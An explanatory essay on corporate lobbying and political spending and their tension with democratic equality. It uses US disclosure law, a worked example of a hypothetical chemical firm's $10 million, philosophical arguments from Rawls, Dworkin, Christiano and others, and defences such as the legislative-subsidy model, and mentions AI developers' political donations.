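# Corporate lobbying, money in politics and democratic equality, with the case of AI developers

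## What counts as lobbying and political spending, and how does the money move?

Companies, unions, associations and rich individuals use money to shape public policy mainly through lobbying and political spending. Lobbying means direct attempts by paid staff or hired firms to influence legislators or officials on law and policy. Political spending consists of gifts to candidates and parties, and election advertising for or against them. Nearly every democracy permits both in some form. The United States permits more than most and publishes more data, so much of the research is about it.

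Corporate lobbying and political spending are in tension with democratic equality, the ideal that citizens stand as equals in making the laws that bind them. The plainest expression of that ideal is the rule of one person, one vote, but no such rule governs money. A large company can keep dozens of lobbyists in Washington all year, while most voters will never meet their senator. Whether these practices can be reconciled with democratic equality is an old question in political philosophy and election law, and the artificial intelligence industry is a new case. The campaign-finance reform group Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The answer depends partly on how such money moves, because each route has its own legal limits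 and degree of secrecy.

### Lobbying

US law allows any company, union, charity or citizen to spend any amount on lobbyists, provided that the spending is publicly disclosed. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbying firms file a quarterly report for each client that lists the lobbyists, the issues, the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted, and the fee. Companies with their own lobbyists file similar reports, as Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* (2026) explains. The reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends. They can show, for example, that a company spent $400,000 lobbying the Senate on solvent rules, but not which senators its lobbyists met or what they asked for.

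The legal definition is also narrow. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes at least a fifth of their working time, so a chief executive who flies in for two meetings does not appear in the reports. Polling, public relations and "grassroots" campaigns, which urge voters to contact their legislators, generally fall outside the definition too. Chicago Booth's *How Lobbying Led to Crony Capitalism*, a podcast transcript, describes one influence campaign that spent $45 million on this kind of work without having to disclose any of it.

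### Money for elections

A campaign contribution is money given to a candidate, party or committee, and the law usually caps it. Companies have been barred from contributing to federal candidates since the Tillman Act of 1907. According to *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi 2025), a survey of how US companies exert influence, the ban left the personal money of executives and owners as the only legal substitute for decades. In 2025 and 2026 an individual could give a federal candidate $3,500 per election, with the primary and general election counted separately. An individual could also give a national party $44,300 a year for its main account and up to $132,900 a year for each of its special accounts, which pay for things like headquarters and lawsuits. *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (Lawlor 2025) lists all the limits. Campaigns must publish the name, occupation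 and employer of anyone who gives more than $200. Company directors and executives account for 19 per cent of all federal campaign donations, by one estimate that Bombardini and Trebbi cite.

A corporate PAC (political action committee) is a fund that a company sets up but whose contributions may not come from the company's own treasury. Employees and shareholders can each give the PAC up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC can give up to $5,000 per election to a candidate and $15,000 a year to a national party. The company may pay the PAC's running costs, which do not appear in any public report. The PAC's contributions do appear in filings to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law. Researchers have studied corporate PAC contributions more than any other form of political spending because the records are good, but the sums are small. All PACs together,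 corporate and otherwise, give roughly half a billion dollars per two-year election cycle.

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums if it makes only independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate without coordination with any campaign. Super PACs grew out of two 2010 court decisions, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*. They may take money from individuals, companies and unions, as the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* confirms, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors. They must name their donors. According to Dominican Republic Post's *How US midterms have cost a record $12bn* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, they usually report monthly in election years and half-yearly otherwise. They report large advertising purchases within a day or two.

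In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limit on how much a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. The caps on individual gifts to candidates and parties survived, according to the law firm Covington in *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). Republicans used the ruling at once. Advertising by their candidates, including coordinated spending, rose by about 40 per cent from 2024, to $2.26 billion, according to Greenwood (2026) in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*.

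Most politically active nonprofits are "social welfare" organisations, called 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code. Anyone, including a company, can give them unlimited amounts, and they do not have to publish their donors' names. Election work must not be their main activity, which many groups take to mean less than half of their spending. Their money is the core of what Americans call dark money, which is political spending whose original donors are undisclosed. Bombardini and Trebbi classify company gifts to these groups as untraceable for both researchers and voters.

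Trade associations collect dues from the firms in an industry, lobby on their behalf and may pay for election advertising. The law does not cap dues. An association files lobbying reports under its own name, so the public can see its quarterly spending but not how much each member paid in.

Inaugural donations pay for the festivities when a new president takes office. Companies may give directly, with no legal limit, and the inaugural committee must name its donors within 90 days of the ceremony. Earlier committees customarily set their own limits, and Campaign Legal Center criticises Donald Trump's 2025 committee for abandoning the custom. Because the election is over, these donations can earn companies goodwill but cannot affect the result.

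These rules depend on enforcement. The FEC needs four votes to approve fines, audits or new regulations, and NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026) reported in the spring of 2026 that the agency had been short of four commissioners since 1 May 2025. It kept publishing reports, but 195 enforcement matters were waiting.

### Following $10 million

Suppose a company called Larkfield Chemicals wants Congress to weaken a planned rule on solvents, and sets aside $10 million for the 2025–26 election cycle. That budget is large but not extreme for a big American company. Bombardini and Trebbi estimate that companies in the S&P 500 stock index had an average political outlay of $7 million in 2015–16, and a median of $2.6 million, including politically motivated charity and the value of connections to officials.

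| Route | Amount | What the public can see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaugural committee, January 2025 | $1.0m | Larkfield's name and the sum | By 20 April 2025 |
| Lobbyists, at $375,000 a quarter | $3.0m | Lobbyists, issues, houses and agencies, the sum | 20 days after each quarter |
| Polling, and adverts urging voters to call Congress | $0.8m | The adverts, but not the budget | Never |
| Running costs of Larkfield's PAC | $0.2m | The PAC's gifts, but not these costs | Never |
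| Trade association | $1.0m | The association's own totals | Never under Larkfield's name |
| Super PAC, 20 October 2026 | $2.0m | Larkfield's name and the sum | 3 December 2026 |
| Nonprofit that gives to a super PAC | $2.0m | The nonprofit's name and the sum | Never under Larkfield's name |

None of the $10 million goes to a candidate's campaign. Larkfield's PAC can give to candidates, but only from money that managers and shareholders contribute, and the company is not allowed to reimburse them.

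Larkfield's direct gift to the super PAC had to be fully disclosed, but voters did not learn of it before the 3 November election. The last report before the election covered money received up to 14 October. Larkfield gave six days later, so its name appeared in the next report, a month after the vote. If it had given in September, reporters could have reported the gift before polling day.

In the last row of the table, Larkfield sends $2 million to a social welfare nonprofit, say Neighbours for Safe Workshops. The nonprofit gives $2 million to a super PAC, which buys adverts against a senator who supports the solvent rule. The super PAC's report accurately lists the nonprofit as the donor, but it doesn't show that the money came from Larkfield. A journalist can look up the nonprofit's annual tax return, but it may not arrive until November 2027, and it lists the nonprofit's total income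 and grants without publicly naming its donors. Elections can't be the nonprofit's main activity, so in practice Larkfield would pick a group that already runs issue campaigns. TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026) describes this as a common way for companies and very rich donors to avoid being named.

A shell company can also hide the source of a donation. Someone at Larkfield forms a limited liability company in a state that does not publish owners' names, and the super PAC reports a gift from an unfamiliar firm whose address is a mailbox. This is riskier, because federal law forbids giving in another person's name. But proving the offence takes an investigation, and the FEC cannot open one without four commissioners. Donors can also route the money through additional groups, which makes it harder to trace.

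By election day, the public could connect about $3.6 million of the $10 million to Larkfield, from the inaugural gift and seven quarters of lobbying. Roughly another $2.4 million came to light in the following months. The remaining $4 million will stay hidden unless someone leaks the records or Larkfield publishes them.

### The present scale

Spending on federal lobbying reached about $5.3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. That figure comes from quarterly disclosure reports, so it leaves out spending that falls outside the legal definition of lobbying.

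The research group OpenSecrets projects that federal spending on the 2026 midterms will total $11.9 billion once all reports are in. International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026) compares this with $8.9 billion in 2022, or about $10.2 billion after inflation. Outside groups account for much of the rise, with an expected $3.9 billion, 85 per cent more than four years earlier. That is more than House and Senate candidates raised, which USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* (2026) puts at about $3.56 billion by early November. The advertising tracker AdImpact counts more than $12 billion, but its figure covers only advertising and includes state and local races. Hamrick (2026), in *What Nearly $12 Billion Couldn't Buy*, warns against comparing the two totals, and adds that at least $1.47 billion of the federal money came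 from dark money groups, already more than in the whole 2024 cycle.

Election totals cover a two-year cycle, while lobbying totals cover a single year, so the gap between them is smaller than it appears. At the 2025 rate, lobbying spending over two years would be about $10.6 billion.

Much of the election money comes from a small number of donors. The 50 largest donors and organisations gave a combined $2.77 billion, and Elon Musk alone gave nearly $450 million, according to Xinhua's *How big money is shaping 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026), which draws on other news agencies. Companies supply a smaller share under their own names. The consumer group Public Citizen, cited in the same article, counted $517 million of corporate spending on federal elections in the 15 months to March 2026, compared with $461 million in the entire 2024 cycle. Any money companies routed through nonprofits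 would be additional.

Business interests spent $2.57 billion on lobbying in 2012, more than three quarters of the total. HuffPost's *America's Lobbying System is Broken* reports that this came to $34 for every dollar from unions and public-interest groups, which implies that those groups spent roughly $76 million between them. Of the 100 organisations that spent the most, 95 represented business. People still quote this old ratio because few have repeated the count. It also leaves out influence that costs little. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, gives nothing to candidates, and the National Rifle Association's PAC gives modest sums, yet Bombardini and Trebbi treat both as powerful because they can mobilise large blocs of voters.

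### Other systems

The European Union handles lobbying through a Transparency Register that the Parliament, the Council and the Commission share. Commissioners and senior officials are supposed to meet only registered organisations, and the Commission publishes those meetings. The public can therefore often find out whom a company met, which American lobbying reports do not include. Registered companies also publish a yearly estimate of their lobbying costs. EU law caps donations to European-level parties at €18,000 per donor a year. Member states set the rules for national elections, and some, like France, ban company donations.

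Britain caps campaign spending. At the 2024 general election, a party that contested every seat in Great Britain could spend about £34 million on its national campaign, and an outside group could spend less than £1 million across the country. Companies doing business in Britain could still give a party any amount, though larger gifts were made public. The United States does nearly the reverse, limiting what a candidate may take from any one donor but letting outside groups spend whatever they can raise.

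## Why would unequal political influence be wrong?

Larkfield Chemicals could spend its whole $10 million without taking away anyone's vote, so a complaint about such spending has to concern something beyond the right to vote, usually influence over decisions. Philosophers disagree about how equal that influence should be and why its equality matters.

Suppose a town of 1,000 voters holds a referendum on banning lorries at night. Marian Holt, who owns the local quarry, opposes the ban, and she is the only resident who can afford an advertising campaign. Without her adverts, the ban would pass by 540 votes to 460. The adverts change 50 voters' minds, and the ban fails by 510 to 490.

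Each convert moves a vote from one side to the other, so 50 converts move the margin by 100. Holt can therefore overturn any majority up to 549 to 451, while a resident who changes his own vote moves the margin by two. If every resident were equally likely to vote either way, a single ballot would decide about one referendum in 40. Holt's adverts would raise her chance of winning from about a half to more than 99 per cent. Real votes are less evenly balanced than coin tosses, which lowers both figures, but the gap remains large.

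Some people see nothing wrong here, because everyone had one vote. David Estlund, in *Political Quality* (2000), calls this view formalist. It holds that the law must give citizens equal political rights but need not equalise what they can achieve with them. Many formalists add that limiting Holt's spending would violate her freedom of speech or her right to use her property as she likes. Egalitarians reply that equal rights are not enough.

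### What should be equal?

The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished a liberty from its worth, meaning how useful it is to the person who has it. He allowed most liberties to be worth more to the rich than to the poor. Everyone has the right to go on a pilgrimage, for instance, but the state need not pay for the journey. He made an exception for political liberties, such as the rights to vote, campaign and run for office. He argued that these must be worth roughly the same to everyone, whatever their wealth or class, and called this the "fair value" of the political liberties.

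Rawls justified the exception partly by arguing that politics has limited space. One person's pilgrimage doesn't get in the way of another's, but people with money can combine to push others out of the political process. Unfairness in that process also spreads, because it makes the laws that govern everything else. William Edmundson's *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020) notes that Rawls never set out the full reasoning clearly, and reconstructs it from two separate strands.

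Rawls's test is whether citizens with similar gifts and motivation have roughly equal chances to influence policy. The town fails this test because a resident who cares as much as Holt and argues as well, but owns no quarry, cannot reach the 50 voters. Rawls thought that a ban on large contributions from rich people or corporations could be a fair response, and that the public should bear much of the cost of elections. But he required that regulations not restrict the content of speech or place an undue burden on any group, and that they be sensibly designed for their purpose. The town could therefore cap everyone's advertising, but it could not ban only the adverts that oppose the lorry ban. Holt could still speak at meetings, and her company could make its case within the cap. In 1976 the US Supreme Court rejected equalising influence as a justification for spending limits, a decision that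 dismayed Rawls.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, distinguished political impact from political influence. A citizen's impact is the difference she can make by her vote or decision alone, and her influence also includes the difference she makes by persuading or inducing others. According to Josse's *Dworkin and Political Equality*, Dworkin began with the principle that citizens deserve equal concern, which can apply to either the results of politics or its procedures.

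The townspeople have equal impact but unequal influence. Dworkin did not think unequal influence was wrong in itself. If a much-loved doctor had changed the same 50 minds because her neighbours trusted her, few people would want the state to intervene. His early objection to the influence of the rich was mainly that they had more money than they should. On that view, much of the objection to Holt's influence disappears if she got her wealth in a just economy. He later defended limits on campaign spending more directly, because he thought citizens needed a fair chance to be heard. On this later view, a company's money is objectionable when it crowds out other voices, but the company may still earn influence through its expertise.

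Other philosophers make equal opportunity for influence the central demand, meaning that equally motivated and able citizens should have equal chances to affect political decisions, whatever their wealth. As Macleod (2014) points out in *Recent developments in areas such as lobbying and voter registration vividly illustrate*, this doesn't require that everyone have the same influence. On this view, for example, a resident who stays at home because politics bores him has no grievance.

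*Money, Politics, and Political Equality* (Cohen 2004) applies this ideal to campaign finance. Harry Brighouse describes it as the equal availability of influence, which requires insulating politics from differences in income and wealth. Thomas Christiano holds that citizens should have equal resources for influencing the decisions that shape their common life. All three would object to Holt's campaign, since equally committed neighbours had no chance to run one. Their views also count against spending from a corporate treasury, because that money gives the people who control it a means of influence that other citizens lack. They would have less reason to object if 500 residents with similar incomes each gave $20 to a campaign, even one on Holt's side.

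Christiano starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and that each has an interest in having their judgement respected. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that this leads to a principle of public equality, which says that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see. So Holt's neighbours must be able to see that their views had the same standing as hers, even if she knows that she has the town's interests at heart.

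Niko Kolodny, another American philosopher, argues that the wrong is social hierarchy. Being subject to someone's superior power places a citizen below that person, much as a servant is below a master, and democracy matters because it prevents this. On his view, the problem does not depend on a bad result. A resident who agrees with Holt about lorries is still her inferior if she can settle the town's affairs and he can't, even in years when she buys no adverts. The same reasoning would count against a company's standing ability to outspend everyone else, even if the company rarely uses it. Kolodny's approach is harder to apply to persuasion, because people who weigh an argument for themselves are not obviously under the speaker's power. An informative advert is therefore easier to defend than a campaign that relies on pressure.

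### How money becomes influence

Holt changed voters' opinions, but money can also influence politics in other ways. Christiano's *Money in Politics* (2012) describes four, and links each to a part of the democratic process and a characteristic problem.

| Mechanism | Example | Part of the process | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for votes | A donor gives to a legislator in exchange for support on a bill | Making laws and policy | Corruption |
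| Money as gatekeeper | A candidate whom no donor likes cannot mount a campaign | Setting the agenda | Inefficiency |
| Money as a means of influencing opinion | Adverts and lobbyists change what voters and legislators believe | Forming opinions and preferences | Distorted deliberation |
| Money as independent political power | An owner can close or move a factory | Carrying out policy within economic limits | Political inequality |

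Gatekeeping is easy to miss because voters never see the candidates who dropped out or the proposals that nobody funded. Suppose every candidate for mayor needs Holt's money to print leaflets. The election may be honest, but no candidate will propose closing the quarry.

Most corporate lobbying works by influencing legislators' opinions. Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, in *Wealth and Power* (2023), give the example of Walmart, which spent $6 million to $8 million a year on lobbying over a decade. It opposed a higher federal minimum wage and supported food stamps, which bring in about $13 billion of its revenue. The book distinguishes this kind of spending from power that arises in the economy itself, which is the hardest kind to regulate.

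### The power to leave

Governments depend on private investment for jobs and tax revenue. Suppose voters elect a government that promises a popular policy, but investors expect the policy to reduce their profits. If many of them move their money abroad, the economy will fall into recession and the government will probably lose the next election. Ministers can foresee this, so they drop the policy. Jaarte uses a case like this to explain what Marxist theorists call the structural dependence of the state on capital. Investors can change policy in this way without hiring a lobbyist, making a donation or even speaking to one another.

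The same thing can happen in the town. If the quarry provides 100 jobs, councillors may decide not to hold a referendum on lorries, and Holt's name won't appear in any spending report.

Christiano argues that companies have a duty to cooperate with aims that citizens have chosen democratically. He gives the example of a legislature that raises the minimum wage to help low-paid workers keep their jobs on better pay. A company that knowingly defeats that aim by sacking them uses a power over policy that ordinary citizens lack. He makes the same complaint about a company that responds to carbon limits by moving to a country with weaker ones.

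*Here, there, or Delaware?* (2023), an article in the journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, agrees that something is wrong in such cases but disagrees about what it is. Its argument concerns the reasons that companies give the public. In 2018, for example, Seattle passed a tax on large employers to fund help for homeless people. Amazon threatened to stop an expansion that would have brought 7,000 jobs, and the council repealed the tax. Jobs are a legitimate thing for a council to consider, but the article objects that Amazon attached their loss to the tax in order to defeat it.

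The article calls this a "created" reason, as opposed to a "natural" one, and borrows the idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's discussion of a kidnapper. A kidnapper can truthfully tell parents that they will get their child back only if they pay. A bystander could innocently tell them the same thing, but the kidnapper cannot use it as a justification, because he made it true. A rough test for companies is whether they would still leave if they had no opinion on the policy. A small business that would have to lay off staff even if its owner supported a higher minimum wage is offering a natural reason. Holt would be offering a created one if she threatened to close the quarry even though it could easily manage without night lorries.

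This test gives better answers than Christiano's in some cases. A factory owner who moves because her workers voted to live somewhere cheaper knows that the town will lose jobs, but she isn't trying to control its laws. An empty threat can distort a debate even though it never defeats a policy directly. The test also applies to causes readers may like. PayPal cancelled a planned facility in North Carolina over a law that stopped cities from banning discrimination based on gender identity. By this standard, the decision was acceptable if PayPal made it because it could no longer recruit staff there, and objectionable if it wanted to punish the state. Legislators who trade votes also create reasons for one another, but according to the article, this is less harmful because each has one vote to trade.

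The test accounts less well for how much power owners have. If a profits tax would make a factory unprofitable, closing it is a natural response, and the owner has done nothing wrong by this standard. But the council still has to give her wishes more weight than anyone else's. The article replies that such an owner claims no more power than she already had. For Christiano, the power she already had is a large part of the problem. Limits on donations or lobbying would not remove that power.

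### Inequality and corruption

People often call all of this corruption. Dawood (2014), in *Classifying Corruption*, separates two complaints that the word can cover. One is that officials use public power for private ends, which can happen under any form of government. The other is that some citizens have more than their share of influence, a complaint particular to democracy.

Holt's referendum campaign was unequal but involved no abuse of public power, since she dealt only with voters. Public power can also be abused when influence is equal. If every resident could offer the mayor an identical envelope of cash in return for a favour, they would have equal influence, but the mayor would still be corrupt.

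Two theorists have identified kinds of corruption that fall between bribery and mere inequality of influence. The political theorist Dennis Thompson uses the term "institutional corruption" for cases in which an official gains something political, such as campaign money, rather than something personal, such as a holiday home. The wrong lies in an improper connection between that gain and a service to the donor, of a kind that tends to damage the institution. If the mayor took Holt's legal campaign gift and then rushed her planning application past the usual checks, that would be institutional corruption, even if he sincerely thought the application was good.

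The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig describes dependence corruption, which can occur without any favours. He argues that the framers of the US Constitution meant Congress to depend on the people alone, but that it has come to depend on donors and lobbyists as well. The town would have the same problem if every serious candidate needed Holt's support. Dawood thinks Lessig's concern is ultimately about a failure of representation.

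The two complaints overlap. Dawood argues that in a democracy we mostly identify the public interest through a fair process in which everyone can take part, so unequal influence tends to turn public power to private ends. She also cites the lawyer David Strauss, who thinks much of the concern about corruption would disappear if influence were suitably equal, though the envelopes show why some of it would remain.

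Rules on gifts and bribery may stop a company from buying favours, but they don't apply to a billionaire who spends $50 million on candidates who already agree with him and asks for nothing. Rawls had this case in mind when he said that wealthy people could control elections without dishonesty, because their shared convictions are enough. Anyone who objects to that spending needs an argument from equality, or an argument that it makes democratic decisions worse.

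### Could unequal influence improve decisions?

Estlund thinks egalitarians neglect the quality of decisions. If equal influence were all that mattered, he says, a coin toss would do as well as an election, because it gives nobody more influence than anyone else. People prefer elections partly because discussion helps voters choose well. More discussion is generally better than less, but a rule may keep influence equal by reducing the amount of discussion.

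Estlund builds the argument on Rawls's own theory of economic justice, which permits inequalities that benefit everyone, including the worst off. A common reply is that influence is different from income, because one person's share can grow only if other people's shares shrink, so an unequal distribution cannot give everyone more. Estlund accepts that this may be so but thinks it misses the point, because citizens with a smaller share of influence could still be better off overall if the extra discussion led to better laws.

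In the town, a strict cap might leave residents with a few leaflets and no idea how many lorries pass at night. Without the cap, Holt might pay for a traffic survey and several radio debates. Estlund thinks unlimited inequality would damage decisions too. His position would let the rich have more influence than others, but a smaller advantage than they had when he wrote.

Ryan Pevnick makes a related argument about Ross Perot, a billionaire who paid for his own presidential campaigns in 1992 and 1996. Perot raised issues that other candidates ignored. Voters he persuaded gained a new choice, and the rest at least heard a committed advocate of a different view. Campaign money often pays for repetition, but Pevnick notes that repetition is useful too, since most people miss an advert the first time.

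Bennett (2020), in *An Epistemic Argument for an Egalitarian Public Sphere*, accepts that the quality of decisions matters and argues that this is a reason for greater equality. Voters have limited attention, he argues, so if campaign spending doubles from one billion dollars to two, they are unlikely to spend twice as long thinking about politics. Much of the extra money competes for the same hours, which raises the price of airtime until only rich donors can afford it. In Britain, 1,163 registered donors supplied half of all private funding for parties in 2017. The rich also tend to have different political views from the poor, so voters may encounter a narrower range of arguments even though they hear more adverts.

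Bennett adds that each individual voter needs to take in a variety of arguments. Somebody who has read a hundred accurate articles in favour of one candidate may be less able to choose well than somebody who has read ten about both. His argument assumes that campaign adverts are honest attempts to persuade, which is generous, and his case would be stronger if they were deceptive.

Which of them is right depends on how much voters have already heard. Holt's radio debates probably help if the town would otherwise vote in near ignorance. In a close Senate race where adverts already fill every break, another $10 million probably adds little knowledge and may make other speakers harder to hear. Estlund's argument is a good reason to avoid very low caps and to publicly fund more debate, but a weak reason to leave spending uncapped. Even a donor like Perot could raise new issues under a generous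 limit.

### Would economic equality make things worse?

Several egalitarians, including Rawls and Brighouse, want to reduce political inequality partly by reducing economic inequality. Freiman (2012), in *Equal Political Liberties*, warns that this could backfire. He argues that a person needs a motive as well as the means to capture political power. Rich people could buy thousands of combs, for example, but don't because they have no use for them. Limits on wealth could strengthen the motive, because political favours become relatively more attractive when the state restricts what people can earn in business.

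Suppose the quarry makes $200,000 a year and Holt has $50,000 to invest. She could buy machinery that adds $20,000 to her annual profit, or fund a campaign to exempt the quarry from a local profits tax. If the tax is 5 per cent, the machinery would earn her an extra $19,000 a year after tax, while an exemption would save her $10,000. If the tax is 30 per cent, the machinery would earn her $14,000 and the exemption would save her $60,000, so the higher tax gives her a good reason to spend the money on politics instead.

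But it also leaves her with less money to do so, and Freiman does not claim to know which effect is larger. He thinks social science has to settle that. He also sets aside campaign finance rules and direct regulation of lobbying, so his argument does not count against them. A cap on campaign spending would make the $50,000 campaign illegal at either tax rate. If anything, his reasoning suggests that a government planning steep taxes on wealth should restrict political spending first.

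His model also concerns people who want private benefits. Many large donors seem to care more about abortion, climate policy or the size of government than about their own tax bills, and higher taxes would not obviously make them care more. Egalitarians also object to these donors' extra influence.

### Is influence too vague a thing to equalise?

Pevnick has a different worry, that principles of equal influence condemn too much. He raises it in *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform* (2016), a review of a book by the election-law scholar Richard Hasen, who wants each voter to have roughly equal political power. But if Hasen's book persuaded the country, Hasen would have far more influence than most citizens, and nobody should mind. Elected presidents also have far more power than other people.

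Pevnick argues that if egalitarians answer that persuasion doesn't count as power, they have no complaint against billionaires whose adverts contain real arguments. Equal opportunity for influence avoids much of this difficulty, because the complaint is then about the source of the advantage. Hasen gained a hearing through expertise, which others could develop, while Holt gained one by owning a quarry. Pevnick agrees that this is an improvement but doubts that it ultimately succeeds. Some of his doubt seems justified, since expertise also depends on education, which costs money, and fame or good looks can win an audience as unfairly as wealth does. Still, a rule can be worth having without removing every unfair advantage, and wealth is easier to measure and limit than fame or looks.

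Pevnick also distinguishes formal power, such as a vote, from informal power, the ability to influence how others use their formal power. Hasen proposes giving every citizen a $100 voucher for political donations and limiting private spending to $500,000 per person over two years, which would let a rich person spend 5,000 times the value of a voucher. Pevnick suggests that most people could accept this, but would be outraged if a media owner offered candidates free airtime in return for 5,000 extra votes. So informal power need not be distributed as equally as formal power.

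This is a good argument against treating Holt's adverts as equivalent to 50 extra ballots, because the 50 residents could have ignored the adverts, whereas the ballots would have counted whatever anyone else thought. But the 50 residents' consent only rules out complaints on their own behalf. The other 949 never agreed that Holt alone should get to address the town at length, and they must live with the lorries too. Informal power can also shape politics before anyone votes, as when candidates drop proposals that donors dislike.

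In a later, narrower paper, *Should campaign finance reform aim to level the playing field?*, Pevnick (2019) argues that reformers have no good justification for giving rival candidates roughly equal funds, while granting that there are important reasons to worry about money in politics. One can accept that conclusion and still object to Holt's position. A popular candidate may fairly raise more than an unpopular one if the money comes from thousands of people who could each afford to give.

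## What is the case for letting companies lobby and spend freely?

Few defenders of corporate lobbying and election spending deny that companies have more influence than most citizens. They argue that this influence does less harm than it seems to, or that limiting it would do more harm. Their main arguments concern the information companies supply, competition between interest groups, the right to act together, and freedom of speech. The free speech argument has mattered most in the United States, because the Supreme Court has based the law on it.

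### Information

Legislators vote on many more subjects than they can study. If Congress is considering a rule on industrial solvents, a solvent manufacturer knows what the substitutes cost, which of them catch fire and how long a factory takes to convert. A congressional aide who covers ten other subjects probably doesn't. The manufacturer has a motive to slant the facts, but its lobbyists deal with the same offices for years, and being caught in one lie can end their access.

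Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, turned this into a formal model. They wanted to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, as studies since the 1960s had found. This makes little sense if lobbying is a form of bribery or persuasion, since allies need neither. The sums also looked too small for bribes. One careful study estimated that farm groups' extra contributions during debate on the 1985 farm bill came to only $180 per vote.

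Their solution was to treat lobbying as a subsidy. An ally in Congress already wants what the lobbyist wants but lacks the time to pursue it, so the lobbyist supplies research, draft amendments, speeches and news of how other members will vote. In the model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. If A is progress on the lobbyist's issue and O is progress on other issues, she chooses the mix that maximises

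U = (O^ρ + (wA)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight she gives the lobbyist's issue, and ρ, which is below 1, determines how willing she is to trade progress on one issue for progress on the other. Economists usually express that willingness as σ = 1/(1 − ρ), where a higher σ means she switches more readily. The lobbyist changes how much she can get done without changing w.

Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and would spend 10 of them on solvents, and that each hour produces one unit of progress. A lobbyist could do 10 hours of solvent work for the senator unconditionally, or could match every hour her staff spend on solvents.

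| Help from the lobbyist | Staff hours on solvents | Lobbyist's hours | Total on solvents | Hours on other issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 free hours | 1 | 10 | 11 | 99 |
| Hour for hour, σ = 2 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 82 |
| Hour for hour, σ = 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 93 |

Most of the free hours don't add to the work on solvents, because the senator moves her own staff to other work. If she already spent half her time on solvents, the same 10 hours would raise the total by five instead of one, so lobbyists do best by helping the allies who already work most on their issue. Hall and Deardorff think matching is closer to real lobbying, because an amendment is no use until the member's staff work on it. Matching always increases work on the lobbyist's issue, but it takes time from other issues only if σ is above 1.

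The model predicts that lobbyists will avoid opponents, rarely approach the undecided and favour committee chairs, who can achieve more with the same help. It also explains why legislators welcome research groups that have no money for campaigns. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, mainly when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the outcome is uncertain.

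On this account, most lobbying involves no deal that anyone could break or conceal, and legislators can serve their constituents better with it than without it. This is the best defence of lobbying, but Hall and Deardorff themselves raise the main objection, which is that the help goes to causes that can afford lobbyists. If the senator spends eight more hours on solvents, some other group of constituents loses eight hours, and neither she nor they may ever know which group it was. She has done nothing dishonest, but she no longer represents her constituents equally. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias on Lessig's version of this complaint, that members of Congress end up giving more time to the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests share.

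A defender can reply that if σ is low, everyone gains something, as in the last row of the table. But the solvent cause still gains most, and the model doesn't settle how large σ is, which is an empirical question. The information argument also supports less than its users often claim. It supports letting companies tell legislators what they know, which a few expert witnesses could do. It doesn't support letting a company supply as many staff hours as it can pay for, or letting it fund election advertising. Congress could also hire more researchers of its own.

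### Competition between groups

Pluralists see politics as a contest among many groups, none of which wins everywhere. James Madison made an early version of this argument in *Federalist No. 10* (1787), hoping that a large republic would contain too many factions for any one to dominate. The political scientist David Truman added in *The Governmental Process* (1951) that people whom a policy threatens tend to organise against it, so the prospect of new groups forming restrains existing ones.

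Businesses also disagree with one another. Steelmakers want tariffs that carmakers oppose, and a company that sells water-based cleaners would welcome the strict solvent rule that Larkfield fears. Some AI developers likewise fund opposite sides of the argument over regulation. On the pluralist view, limits on lobbying could make matters worse by favouring people with other kinds of influence, such as newspaper owners and former ministers.

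E. E. Schattschneider, another American political scientist, replied in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the pluralists' heavenly chorus "sings with a strong upper-class accent". Most citizens belong to no group that lobbies. He also argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join it. The weaker side needs to draw in a wider public, while the stronger side prefers to settle things in private, so a system in which specialists bargain over details in committee rooms suits the stronger side.

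The economist Mancur Olson explained why the missing groups don't form. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each of them benefits whether or not they help. Suppose a weaker solvent rule would save Larkfield and four other chemical companies $20 million a year each, and would cost the public $300 million a year in illness, or $3 for each of 100 million households. A $2 million campaign would raise the weaker rule's chances by 20 percentage points. That is worth $4 million a year to Larkfield, so it would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four companies gave nothing. An equally effective opposing campaign would be worth 60 cents a year to each household. If every household gave a dime, they could spend five times as much as Larkfield, but each would do better by keeping its dime and letting the others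 pay.

Truman's idea that people who are harmed will organise therefore holds better for five companies than for 100 million households. Large groups do form, but Olson thought they usually needed compulsion, such as mandatory union dues, or a private benefit for members, such as cheap insurance.

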